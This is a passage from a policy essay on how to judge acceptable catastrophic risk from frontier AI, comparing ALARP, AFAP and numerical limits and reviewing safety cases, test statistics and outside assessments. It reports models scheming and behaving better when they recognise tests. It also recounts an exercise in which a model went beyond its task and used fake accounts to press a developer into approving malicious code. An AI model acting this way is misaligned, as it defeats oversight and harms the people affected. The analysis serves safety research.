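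The 10 per cent rule is worse because the permitted addition grows with the total. Koessler and colleagues recommend stating marginal risk in absolute terms for a related reason: a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from sharks. They also warn against counting models that competitors are expected to release. Each company could then behave recklessly because it assumed the others would.

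OpenAI's three conditions limit the damage but do not remove it. A company that must stay slightly safer than the least careful developer can still end up close to that developer's standard, and so can everyone else. The condition on overall risk helps only if OpenAI considers all earlier increases together, which the policy does not clearly require.

Anthropic has tried to make the problem visible. When the industry's total risk is high and the company relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models compare with its competitors' and what it has done to press for regulation. If the marginal-risk argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. These are useful checks on whether the company is being honest with itself, but they would not stop total risk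 from rising if every company made the same argument in good faith.

A fixed baseline would prevent some of this drift. OpenAI already uses one to measure capabilities, by asking whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic compares a model's help with novel weapons to a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Neither company uses a fixed date when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. European transport regulators instead require each new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. That rule raises the standard whenever a company builds a safer system, and it avoids a weakness of marginal risk, which can let one company's carelessness lower the standard for the next.

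Google makes a sensible exception for models that could greatly speed up AI research. It does not list rivals' models as a consideration when judging safeguards on how people use such a model, although it still allows comparison with them when judging security against theft. Much of the danger is that a company's own model may act against the company's intentions, and a competitor's unsafe model does not reduce that danger.

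ALARP has the same problem. It weighs the cost of a safeguard against the harm it would prevent, and that harm shrinks if attackers can switch to another company's model. The cost may then look grossly disproportionate. British courts did not have to consider this, because supporting a mine's roof protected the miners under it even if the mine next door was unsafe. A numerical limit on the total risk from all developers would avoid the problem, but a regulator would have to divide the permitted risk among them.

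### California and New York

American state laws have given the company policies legal force without choosing a criterion. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, including from models they use only internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

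California's SB 53 specifies how large a catastrophe must be. OpenAI's summary of the risks it has to cover refers to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. HSE's 2001 limit for major industrial sites also happens to start at 50 deaths, but it sets a maximum frequency, which SB 53 does not. SB 53 therefore contains none of the three criteria. It also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because a regulator would struggle to show that a company had broken a promise to keep risk "acceptable".

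New York came closer than California to setting a standard. The RAISE Act, as passed by the state legislature in June 2025, would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Courts would probably have applied this much as they apply negligence law, by comparing the risk with the cost of preventing it. That would have been closer to ALARP than anything in SB 53, though without ALARP's gross disproportion test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, which emphasizes disclosure.

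### Who should choose the number

Companies are badly placed to set any numerical limit, because they profit from a lenient one and other people bear most of the risk. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Anthropic largely agrees, at least about who should judge safety. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

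A regulator would still need a basis for the number, and regulators usually copy a limit from another industry. This works acceptably for individual risk, where many regulators have settled on 1 in a million per year. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year, so a regulator could find a precedent for almost any figure in that range.

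The choice of precedent matters even more for a catastrophe that could kill everyone. A 1 in a million chance per year of such a catastrophe would meet the common standard for individual risk, but in a world of about 8 billion people it amounts to an average of 8,000 deaths a year. If a regulator instead extended HSE's 2001 limit to 8 billion deaths, without extra aversion to large accidents, the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion per year, which is 800,000 times stricter. Both limits are based on numbers that British regulators have used, but nobody could demonstrate that an AI model met the second, and HSE never intended its figure for this purpose.

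Another method weighs the technology's benefits against its risks. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death from aviation data, because aviation has good accident statistics, and they used airline revenue to measure the benefit. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI because a scientific discovery may be worth far more to the public than to the company whose model helped make it, and because a company can earn a lot from a product that leaves other people worse off.

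Some researchers want the public to have a direct say, for example through panels of people from different groups. There is a good case for this, because the public would bear the risk without having agreed to it. But the lack of public information that troubled Sir Frank Layfield at the Sizewell B inquiry is also a problem here, and AI adds the difficulty that experts disagree about the risk.

A survey could ask what yearly probability of catastrophe people would accept, but the answers would need to be interpreted carefully. Few people have much practice distinguishing a 1 in a million chance from a 1 in 100 million chance. In the British research on railway deaths, people also gave different answers when they considered their own safety than when they set priorities as citizens. For a catastrophe that could affect everyone, the citizens' view seems the better guide. The questions would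 also have to describe what people would give up under a stricter limit, such as delayed medical advances, and who would benefit from a looser one.

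## Whether developers can show that a model is safe enough, 2024 to 2026

Somebody will have to check that developers meet the criterion for frontier AI, whoever sets it. British offshore operators must convince HSE with a safety case before they can run a platform. AI developers have no such duty in the EU or the United States. Since 2024, though, researchers have tried to work out what a safety case for a frontier model would contain, and outside assessors have begun to examine companies' arguments about their own models. The assessors have sometimes agreed that the risk was low but rejected the company's argument for that conclusion.

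### The first safety case proposals

Two papers from 2024 shaped most of the later work. *Safety Cases*, published in March by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, describes how a developer could build a safety case for a frontier model. The developer would describe the model and everything around it, such as monitoring and users, and list the catastrophes to avoid. It would then divide this system into parts and ask how each part, alone or with others, could cause one of those catastrophes.

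Clymer and colleagues described four arguments that a developer could make:

- The model is unable to cause a catastrophe.
- The model might be able to, but controls around it would prevent one.
- The model could cause a catastrophe despite the controls, but it is trustworthy and will not.
- For much more powerful systems, AI advisers with a good record judge the model to be safe.

Inability is the easiest of these to test. For cyberattacks, a developer would list the ways a model could help an attacker, choose tasks the attacker would have to complete, and test whether the model can do them. If it fails at tasks easier than a real attack, it probably can't carry out the attack. This argument is fairly strong if the testers have tried hard to bring out the model's abilities, but developers can't make it once the model can do the tasks. OpenAI can't use it for cyberattacks by GPT-6 Astra,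 which it has classed as Critical, and has to argue from safeguards or from the model's behaviour instead.

The other paper, *Safety cases for frontier AI* by Marie Buhl and colleagues, appeared in October 2024. Three of its five authors had also written the paper on risk thresholds. Buhl and colleagues divided a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. An acceptability criterion would belong among the objectives. They admitted that it was still largely unclear what a safety case for frontier AI would look like.

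### What established safety cases contain

According to Feakins and colleagues, AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Their main objection is that AI safety cases rely mostly on tests at release. A developer tests a finished model, finds no serious problem and concludes that it is safe to deploy. In other industries, work on the safety case starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired. Aircraft engines are safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout development that reduced the chance of harm, and tests such as firing birds at an engine are only one step.

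Feakins and colleagues show what a fuller record might include for biological and chemical weapons. The developer would first ask whether it could remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data. If there is too much data to remove all of that knowledge, the developer would train the model to refuse dangerous requests. Because this training works imperfectly, the developer would also train the model to reason about safety rules before answering. A named person would then decide whether to accept the residual risk or spend more on reducing it. A hazard log would track each hazard and who has to deal with it.

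The criticism is partly about emphasis, since Buhl and colleagues did briefly discuss the rest of a system's life. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning good arguments into fixed standards, because a safety case is supposed to fit its system. This objection is less convincing when compliance has to be checkable. Medical device makers came to rely on standards because an inspector can check them.

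A record of the whole process would be an improvement under ALARP because an assessor could see which safeguards the developer considered and why it rejected some of them. The Coal Board could not show this in *Edwards*. But Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so many developers would have to start by making such a list.

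A hazard log is weaker evidence of how much risk remains. The Nimrod's safety case was also a long record of hazards, and it did not show that the aircraft was safe. An aircraft engineer can usually explain why a stronger part will fail less often, but an AI developer often can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour and has to test the finished model. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation group, in which extra training reduced a model's scheming from over 10 per cent of tests to under 1 per cent. The same research found that models behaved better when they recognised that they were being tested. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use, and even a well-kept hazard log would not show how much.

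Feakins and colleagues recommend ALARP for catastrophic risks, but their reasoning has a gap. They note that even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe appears to have infinite severity, and suggest that ALARP solves this by allowing release once further precautions would be grossly disproportionate. But no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so ALARP can permit a release only if someone first gives the catastrophe a finite value. At the pipeline operators' figure of £2.5 million per death, removing a one in a million chance of killing 8 billion people is worth £20 billion before applying a disproportion factor.

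### How much a clean test record proves

Developers would have to rely mainly on tests to show that a model meets a numerical limit. The 3/*n* rule for years without a catastrophe also applies to tests in which nothing goes wrong.

Suppose a model has the same unknown probability *p* of failing in each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of *n* trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. If *p* is so high that this chance is below 5 per cent, a clean record would be surprising, and the tester can reject that value of *p* with 95 per cent confidence. The highest value that the tester can't reject comes from setting the chance equal to 5 per cent:

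(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

A developer therefore needs about 3 million trials without a failure to support a limit of one in a million. For 99 per cent confidence, which J. Bowen proposed for catastrophes, it needs about 4.6 million.

| Limit on failures per trial | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99% confidence |
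|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

If one trial fails, the 95 per cent bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the developer would need about 4.7 million trials in total to support the same limit of one in a million.

Running this many trials is more practical for a chatbot than for an aircraft. At hypothetical prices, 3 million short exchanges at one cent each would cost $30,000, while 3 million long tasks for an AI agent at $100 each would cost $300 million. Failures also have to be detected. If an automatic checker catches only half of them, the developer needs twice as many trials.

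Whether risk is measured per request or per year also matters. If users send a model 100,000 dangerous requests a day and it wrongly answers one in a million, it will give a dangerous answer about once every ten days. Very few of those answers would lead to a catastrophe, but the tests can't measure how few. Applying a limit on catastrophes per year therefore requires assumptions about what attackers would do with the answers.

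### When the rule fails

The 3/*n* rule applies only if real use resembles the tests, and attackers have an incentive to make it differ. Suppose one phrasing in 10 million gets past a safeguard. A developer who tries 3 million random phrasings has about a 74 per cent chance of missing it and would then report a failure rate below one in a million. An attacker who searches systematically may find the phrasing and use it every time. Hiring people to attack the safeguards before release is more informative than random testing, but the result depends on how their skill and persistence compare with those of later attackers.

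The rule also fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognises a share *r* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide evidence about real use, so the bound becomes 3/(n × (1 − r)). If the model recognises 99 per cent of 3 million tests, the developer has 30,000 useful trials and can support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no evidence about real use. Nobody can measure *r* reliably, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

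In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR warned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends.

A later incident shows how hard it is to interpret an improvement. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a hacking exercise. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

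Nine failures in 43 runs suggest a failure rate of roughly 11 to 35 per cent under those conditions. Even 43 clean runs would have ruled out only rates above about 7 per cent, by the 3/*n* rule. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the models noticed that they were being tested. These explanations have opposite implications for safety, and counting clean runs can't show which is right.

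### Estimates from models and experts

Since no test can reproduce a whole catastrophe, some researchers estimate its probability in steps, much as nuclear engineers do with fault trees. The most detailed attempt for cyberattacks is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, mostly from SaferAI. They built nine models of different kinds of attack. Each estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm they do, with and without help from AI.

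In a Delphi study, human experts estimated what a given score on two tests of hacking ability would mean for real attacks. Participants in such a study give their estimates separately and can revise them after seeing the others' reasoning. The team also used language models to simulate experts making the same estimates. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the ranges of estimates to produce a range for the total harm. The results suggested that AI makes attacks faster and more effective and lets attackers reach more targets, though the effects differ between attacks.

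This method shows which assumptions matter, but errors in the individual factors compound. Suppose a risk estimate is the product of four independent factors, each of which could be three times too high or too low. The combined estimate could then be about nine times too high or too low (3 to the power √4). If each of these ranges covers 90 per cent of the possibilities, a developer that wanted 95 per cent confidence that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 would need a best estimate below 1 in 90,000. If all four factors were wrong in the same direction, perhaps because the experts shared a mistaken belief about attackers, the combined estimate could be wrong by a factor of 81.

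*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), from the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3 per cent. The median rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that an AI model could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Assuming the same capability, but with safeguards on the models and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, it was 0.4 per cent.

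Taken at face value, these medians mean that such AI adds about 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk without the safeguards and 0.1 with them. Even the lower figure, 1 in 1,000, is ten times the 1 in 10,000 limit in the earlier example of a developer setting a capability threshold. But it covers all AI models and depends on DNA screening, which AI developers don't control.

The experts' record is a reason to treat their estimates with caution. Most of them didn't expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but further testing found that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. Nobody can check their estimates of epidemics this way, and there is little reason to think they are more accurate.

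Different groups of experts can also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament by the same institute, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, about eight times the median of 0.38 per cent among forecasters with strong records. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. A company could defend using either group's estimate. Expert estimates are useful for comparing safeguards, such as DNA screening and refusals, but they are much too uncertain to show that a model is just below a limit.

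### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The best public test of a company's case that its models are safe enough is METR's review of the discussion of misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), which covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. The report closely resembles a safety case, with eight main claims and evidence for each.

Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, and that the expected harm from the misalignment it knew about was low. It considered it "very unlikely" that a model was severely misaligned in every setting without anyone knowing, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, how it had trained these models, and its alignment tests. It thought its safeguards were "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it was wrong.

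Terms such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely" are difficult to compare with a numerical limit. Suppose severe misalignment is "very unlikely", meaning 2 per cent, and the safeguards are "somewhat likely" to work, meaning 60 per cent (both figures are invented). The chance that a model is severely misaligned and the safeguards fail is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 1 in 125. The chance of a catastrophe would be lower, because the model would also need the ability and the opportunity to cause one. How much lower depends heavily on how capable the model is.

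The reasons may also fail together, like two emergency pumps that share a power supply. If models can hide misalignment from tests, both Anthropic's current tests and its belief that earlier models were safe are less reliable. Anthropic listed this as a limitation and acknowledged that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from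 the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

This endorsement is much weaker than the agreement on "low" implies. Limited capability is a form of the inability argument, which becomes less convincing as models become more capable. METR had also relied on it a year earlier, when it agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 was low. If the next model is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, Anthropic will need better evidence about its safeguards and the model's intentions than the evidence METR found inadequate.

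Jurkovic and colleagues described their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after receiving the company's comments.

METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's case on automated research, where the worry is that AI could speed up its own development faster than people can manage. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The tests were no longer hard enough to measure the models' abilities, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to judge them. METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other evidence.

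By November the margin looked smaller. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Capability thresholds are supposed to be easier to apply than limits on risk. If the company and a well-informed assessor can't settle whether a model has crossed one, a regulator would struggle to enforce the threshold.

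### What outside assessors can see

Assessors' access to models has improved quickly. In a one-month pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine internal models and their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The study assessed the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally.

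Anthropic went further in October, when it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic can't veto what they publish but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

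METR could publish its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the assessors had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern about a dangerous technology, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed. METR was allowed to describe what kinds of evidence were missing, and it reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

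Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. In Cotra's view, assessors should therefore concentrate on producing evidence about the risks and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then try the same safeguards, and outside scientists could judge whether the assessors had done a good job.

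Cotra's argument is persuasive for loss of control, where even experts with full access disagree about what the evidence means. It is harder to apply to biological weapons, because a detailed account of how a safeguard fails could help an attacker. A regulator with the power to see everything would partly solve this problem. HSE has that power offshore and can also refuse permission to operate, which METR can't do. METR can publish its disagreement, but Anthropic still decides whether to release the model.

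### Which criterion an assessor could check today

AFAP is the easiest of the three criteria to check, at least for safeguards that already exist. An assessor inside a company can see whether it monitors its internal agents or filters dangerous material from its training data, and compare this with what other developers do, without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. But nobody can confirm that a developer has taken every possible measure, including those no one has thought of, so an assessor can more easily show that a developer has failed to comply than that it has fully complied.

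Under the ALARP criterion (as low as reasonably practicable), an assessor can check whether the developer has listed further safeguards, estimated their costs honestly and given reasons for rejecting them. Tests can give some idea of how much a safeguard helps, although attackers who adapt to it may reduce the benefit. The baseline risk is the hardest part to estimate, but a rough estimate may be enough.

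Suppose a safeguard costs £20 million a year and would prevent 90 per cent of attacks that would each kill 1,000 people. If preventing a death is valued at £2.5 million and the disproportion factor is 10, the developer may refuse the safeguard only if the yearly chance of such an attack is below about 1 in 1,100. The assessor only has to judge whether the chance is clearly above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly. Where experts' estimates fall on both sides, the answer depends on who has the burden of proof, which British law puts on the employer.

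A numerical limit on the risk of catastrophe is the hardest to check, because it requires an estimate of the total remaining risk, including risk from attackers and from behaviour that nobody has seen. The simplest numerical limits, such as a maximum share of harmful requests that a model may answer in a standard test, are easy to check but do not directly limit the risk of catastrophe. Tests and expert estimates are too imprecise to show that a developer meets a strict limit on that risk. An assessor might be able to show that a developer far exceeds a loose limit, for example if a model failed repeatedly in a small number of tests.

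## The three criteria applied to one release decision

Suppose a new model might help someone cause an event, such as an engineered epidemic, that kills one million people. The developer could add one more safeguard, which would halve the yearly probability of the event. It has to decide whether to add it and whether to release the model at all. The case is invented, but the value of a life and the limits on risk come from British practice.

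### What ALARP would require

The cost-benefit formula that HSE drafted for chemical plants also works here. Take the pipeline operators' value of £2.5 million per prevented death and a disproportion factor of 10. If the yearly probability without the safeguard is *p*, the safeguard prevents an average of p/2 × 1,000,000 deaths a year. The developer must add it unless its yearly cost is more than:

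p/2 × 1,000,000 × £2.5 million × 10 = p × £12.5 trillion

| Yearly probability without the safeguard | Average deaths prevented per year | Value of preventing them | Most the developer must spend per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5 | £1.25 million | £12.5 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50 | £125 million | £1.25 billion |
| 1 in 100 | 5,000 | £12.5 billion | £125 billion |

If the safeguard costs £200 million a year, the developer must add it when the probability is above 1 in 62,500 and may refuse it below that. Two honest teams could reach opposite answers if one estimated 1 in 10,000 and the other 1 in a million. The other inputs matter much less. Reducing the disproportion factor from 10 to 3 cuts the required spending by about two-thirds, while moving from the top estimate in the table to the bottom one changes it by a factor of 10,000.

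A developer that is unsure of the probability should average the estimates it considers plausible, weighted by its confidence in each, because other people will die if its best guess is wrong. Suppose it is 90 per cent confident that the probability is 1 in a million, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is about 1 in 1,000, so the developer must spend up to £12.5 billion a year, a thousand times what its best guess implies. If it gave the pessimistic estimate a weight of only 1 per cent, the figure would still be about £1.26 billion. But this means the budget depends mostly on how much weight the developer gives to the most worried experts.

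ALARP also applies to the decision to release. At a starting probability of 1 in 100, the safeguard leaves a yearly chance of 1 in 200, or an average of 5,000 deaths a year. Withholding the model would prevent those deaths. ALARP therefore permits release only if withholding the model would cost more than £125 billion a year, which means developers of more valuable models may risk more deaths.

### What a numerical limit would require

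If HSE's 2001 limit for major industrial sites is extended with no extra aversion to large accidents, the maximum annual frequency of accidents that kill N or more people is F(N) = 0.01/N. For one million deaths, the limit is 1 in 100 million per year.

| Yearly probability without the safeguard | Compared with the limit | With the safeguard | Risk to each person, without the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
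| 1 in 1 million | 100 times too high | 50 times too high | 1 in 8 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times too high | 5,000 times too high | 1 in 80 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1 million times too high | 500,000 times too high | 1 in 800,000 |

The developer could not release the model in any of these cases, with or without the safeguard. The safeguard would change the decision only if the starting probability were between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 50 million, and no existing method could show that it was.

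If a regulator ruled out cost-benefit tests above this limit, as HSE did for intolerable individual risks, the developer in this example would not use the ALARP calculation.

The extension is a weak basis for such a strict result. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, process safety consultants Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) explain that HSE set only one point for societal risk and later drew a line through it. The paper's graph of that line stops at 1,000 deaths, a thousandth of one million.

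The line also limits every activity to the same average of 0.01 deaths a year, which is the frequency multiplied by the number of deaths at any point on it. With a disproportion factor of 10, halving a risk of that size is worth at most £125,000 a year. The limit might be reasonable for one chemical site, but a frontier model could benefit far more people, which is an argument for a looser limit. On the other hand, Stanley and colleagues report that engineers usually make the target for a single accident scenario ten times stricter, to leave room for other accidents at the same site. An AI developer that did this would aim for 1 in a billion.

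Other precedents are much stricter. The Dutch line, with its exponent of 2, would allow an event that kills a million people only once in a million billion years. Kent (2003), writing about particle colliders in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, started from British radiation policy, which ruled out a risk of more than 1 in a million per year of killing about five people. Extending this policy to everyone alive, Kent also got a limit of about 1 in a million billion per year. HSE's line would allow a catastrophe that kills everyone at 1 in 800 billion per year, which is over a thousand times looser than Kent's limit.

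### Why a limit on individual risk would permit extinction

The last column of the table shows a different problem. Even if the model had a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a million deaths, each person's own risk would be only 1 in 800,000, close to the level that HSE calls broadly acceptable. The formula is:

individual risk = number of deaths × yearly frequency ÷ number of people exposed

If the event kills everyone exposed to it, individual risk equals the yearly frequency of the event. HSE's limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 per year, would therefore permit a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of human extinction. That is equivalent to 800,000 expected deaths a year, and about a 1 per cent chance of extinction per century.

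The individual limit is meant to stop an operator from placing too much risk on any one person, however few people are exposed. Stanley and colleagues list tightening this limit when an accident could kill more people as a common error, because limits on societal risk are meant to account for the number of deaths. A regulator that adopted only the individual limit for AI would have no protection against the worst outcomes.

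The extended line is hard to apply in practice because a developer would have to rule out dangers far less likely than any in its evidence. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid ten kilometres wide, which could plausibly wipe out humanity, hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. The limit of 1 in 800 billion is 8,000 times lower than that natural risk. People can't refuse the asteroid risk, so it doesn't justify an equal risk from AI.

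People who need such a number may invent one. Kent recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton reportedly would have stopped the first atomic bomb tests if the chance of igniting the atmosphere and causing a global catastrophe had been above three in a million, and said that the calculated figure was slightly lower. But the wartime analysis gave physical reasons why the reaction could not spread, and contained no such probability. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem, thought that Compton had made the figure up. The physical argument was good evidence of safety, and the number only made it look more precise.

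### Whether delay and non-release are "possible" measures

Under strict AFAP, the developer must add the safeguard at all three probabilities, whatever it costs, so the decision doesn't depend on the disputed value of *p*. But if the probability is 1 in a million, the safeguard prevents one death every two years on average. At £1 billion a year, it would cost £2 billion per death prevented.

Once the developer has added every safeguard it can, it could still withhold the model. If withholding counts as a possible measure, AFAP forbids releasing any model that carries any risk, just as it would require closing every staircase.

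European law offers some support for a narrower reading of AFAP, in which the developer must build the model as safely as it can and another criterion determines whether it may release the model. Both the 1993 medical device directive and Article 9 of the AI Act require companies to reduce risk through design, which assumes that they will make the product. Article 9 also has a separate test for the remaining risk. This division is sensible, but it means AFAP doesn't determine whether the developer may release the model, which is the main question in this case.

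Delay is harder to classify, because a delayed model still reaches the public. Suppose that each month of further safety work reduces the remaining risk by 5 per cent, starting from 1 in 10,000 per year. The first month lowers the average toll by 5 deaths a year, and the sixtieth by about 0.24. Another month of work would always reduce the risk further, so under strict AFAP the developer could never stop.

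Under the 2017 device definition, the developer could stop delaying release once further delay worsened the benefit-risk ratio. Under ALARP, it could stop once the burden of another month's delay was grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Either way, the developer has to compare what people gain from waiting with what they lose, which strict AFAP was supposed to avoid.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

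The economist Martin Weitzman argued in 2009 that such comparisons can fail when the worst outcomes are bad enough. His paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, contains a result he called the dismal theorem, which depends on two assumptions.

In a fat-tailed distribution, very bad outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. Weitzman argued that fat tails are natural when people have limited data about something unprecedented, because the data can't rule out extremes. In an invented example, an event that kills 1,000 people has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event only five times less likely.

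| Deaths | Yearly chance | Average deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 25,000 | 4 |
| 1 million | 1 in 125,000 | 8 |
| 10 million | 1 in 625,000 | 16 |
| 100 million | 1 in 3.1 million | 32 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 15.6 million | 64 |

The total is 127 deaths a year, and about half comes from the last row, the event that is least likely and hardest to study. If the rows continued forever, the total would be infinite.

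The other assumption is that losses have no upper bound. In the standard economic model that Weitzman used, an extra pound is worth more to people the poorer they are, and its value grows without limit as their consumption approaches zero. Under both assumptions, the expected value of securing a little future consumption is infinite, so cost-benefit analysis would recommend giving up almost everything today to secure it.

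William Nordhaus, another economist, replied that the theorem holds only under special conditions. He objected in particular to the unlimited value it places on avoiding ruin, which implies that people would pay any amount to remove the tiniest chance of it. Robert Pindyck pointed out that this value is no longer infinite if the value of an extra pound has an upper limit, and that there may be a strong case for precautions even without fat tails. Weitzman did not recommend unlimited spending. He set a limit on the loss, related to the value people place on survival, but warned that the answer depended heavily on the limit he chose.

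The replies convincingly rule out an infinite total. If only deaths among people now alive count, an AI catastrophe can't kill more than about 8 billion, so the table has to end. But the underlying difficulty remains, because even a finite total depends mostly on the rows with the least evidence, much as the developer's budget depended on its most pessimistic estimate.

### Whether ALARP can handle infinite severity

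No finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm, so under ALARP the developer would have to take every precaution that had any effect, including withholding the model. This would make ALARP the strictest form of AFAP, which counts against the claim by Feakins and colleagues that ALARP "ameliorates" the problem of apparently infinite severity.

The cost-benefit formula may also give no answer. Suppose the model would help scientists prevent a natural pandemic that had a tiny chance of ending humanity. Withholding the model would then also carry an infinite expected loss, and dividing one infinity by another is undefined.

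*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), by Nassim Taleb and colleagues, accepts that the harm is infinite and rejects cost-benefit analysis instead. They argue that ruin lasts for ever, while the possible gains are "necessarily finite". They are right that people can't learn from extinction. But the harm lasts only as long as humanity would otherwise have survived, which may be a very long time but is presumably not for ever.

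Kent made a rough estimate of that loss. If 10 billion people lived at any time, each for a century, over the billion years that the Earth may remain habitable, extinction today would prevent about 10^17 lives. Now suppose that a safeguard reduces the chance of extinction by one in a billion. With £2.5 million per life and a disproportion factor of 10, the most a developer would have to spend on it is:

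- £200 million, if only the 8 billion people now alive count;
- £2,500 trillion, if all the future lives count equally, which is more than 20 times the world's yearly economic output.

The second figure is finite, but no developer could use it. ALARP gives a workable answer only if someone first decides how much weight to give the future, and neither the British cases nor HSE's guidance settles that.

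Even the value of the present population is disputed. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of lawsuits over particle accelerators, describes an attempt by the American judge Richard Posner to price extinction. Posner valued each life at $50,000, or $300 trillion for 6 billion people, and doubled the total to allow for future generations. The study rightly calls his analysis fragile. At the $11.8 million per life that the US Department of Transportation used in 2021, the same 6 billion people would be worth about 118 times Posner's doubled total.

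Feakins and colleagues have a better case if ALARP is a judgment about particular measures rather than a formula. A developer can reasonably refuse a safeguard that achieves almost nothing, and a judge who looked at "the whole circumstances", as Lord Reid did in *Marshall*, would probably agree. However, the judge would then be treating the catastrophe as a very large but finite harm.

### How far ordinary cost-benefit analysis goes

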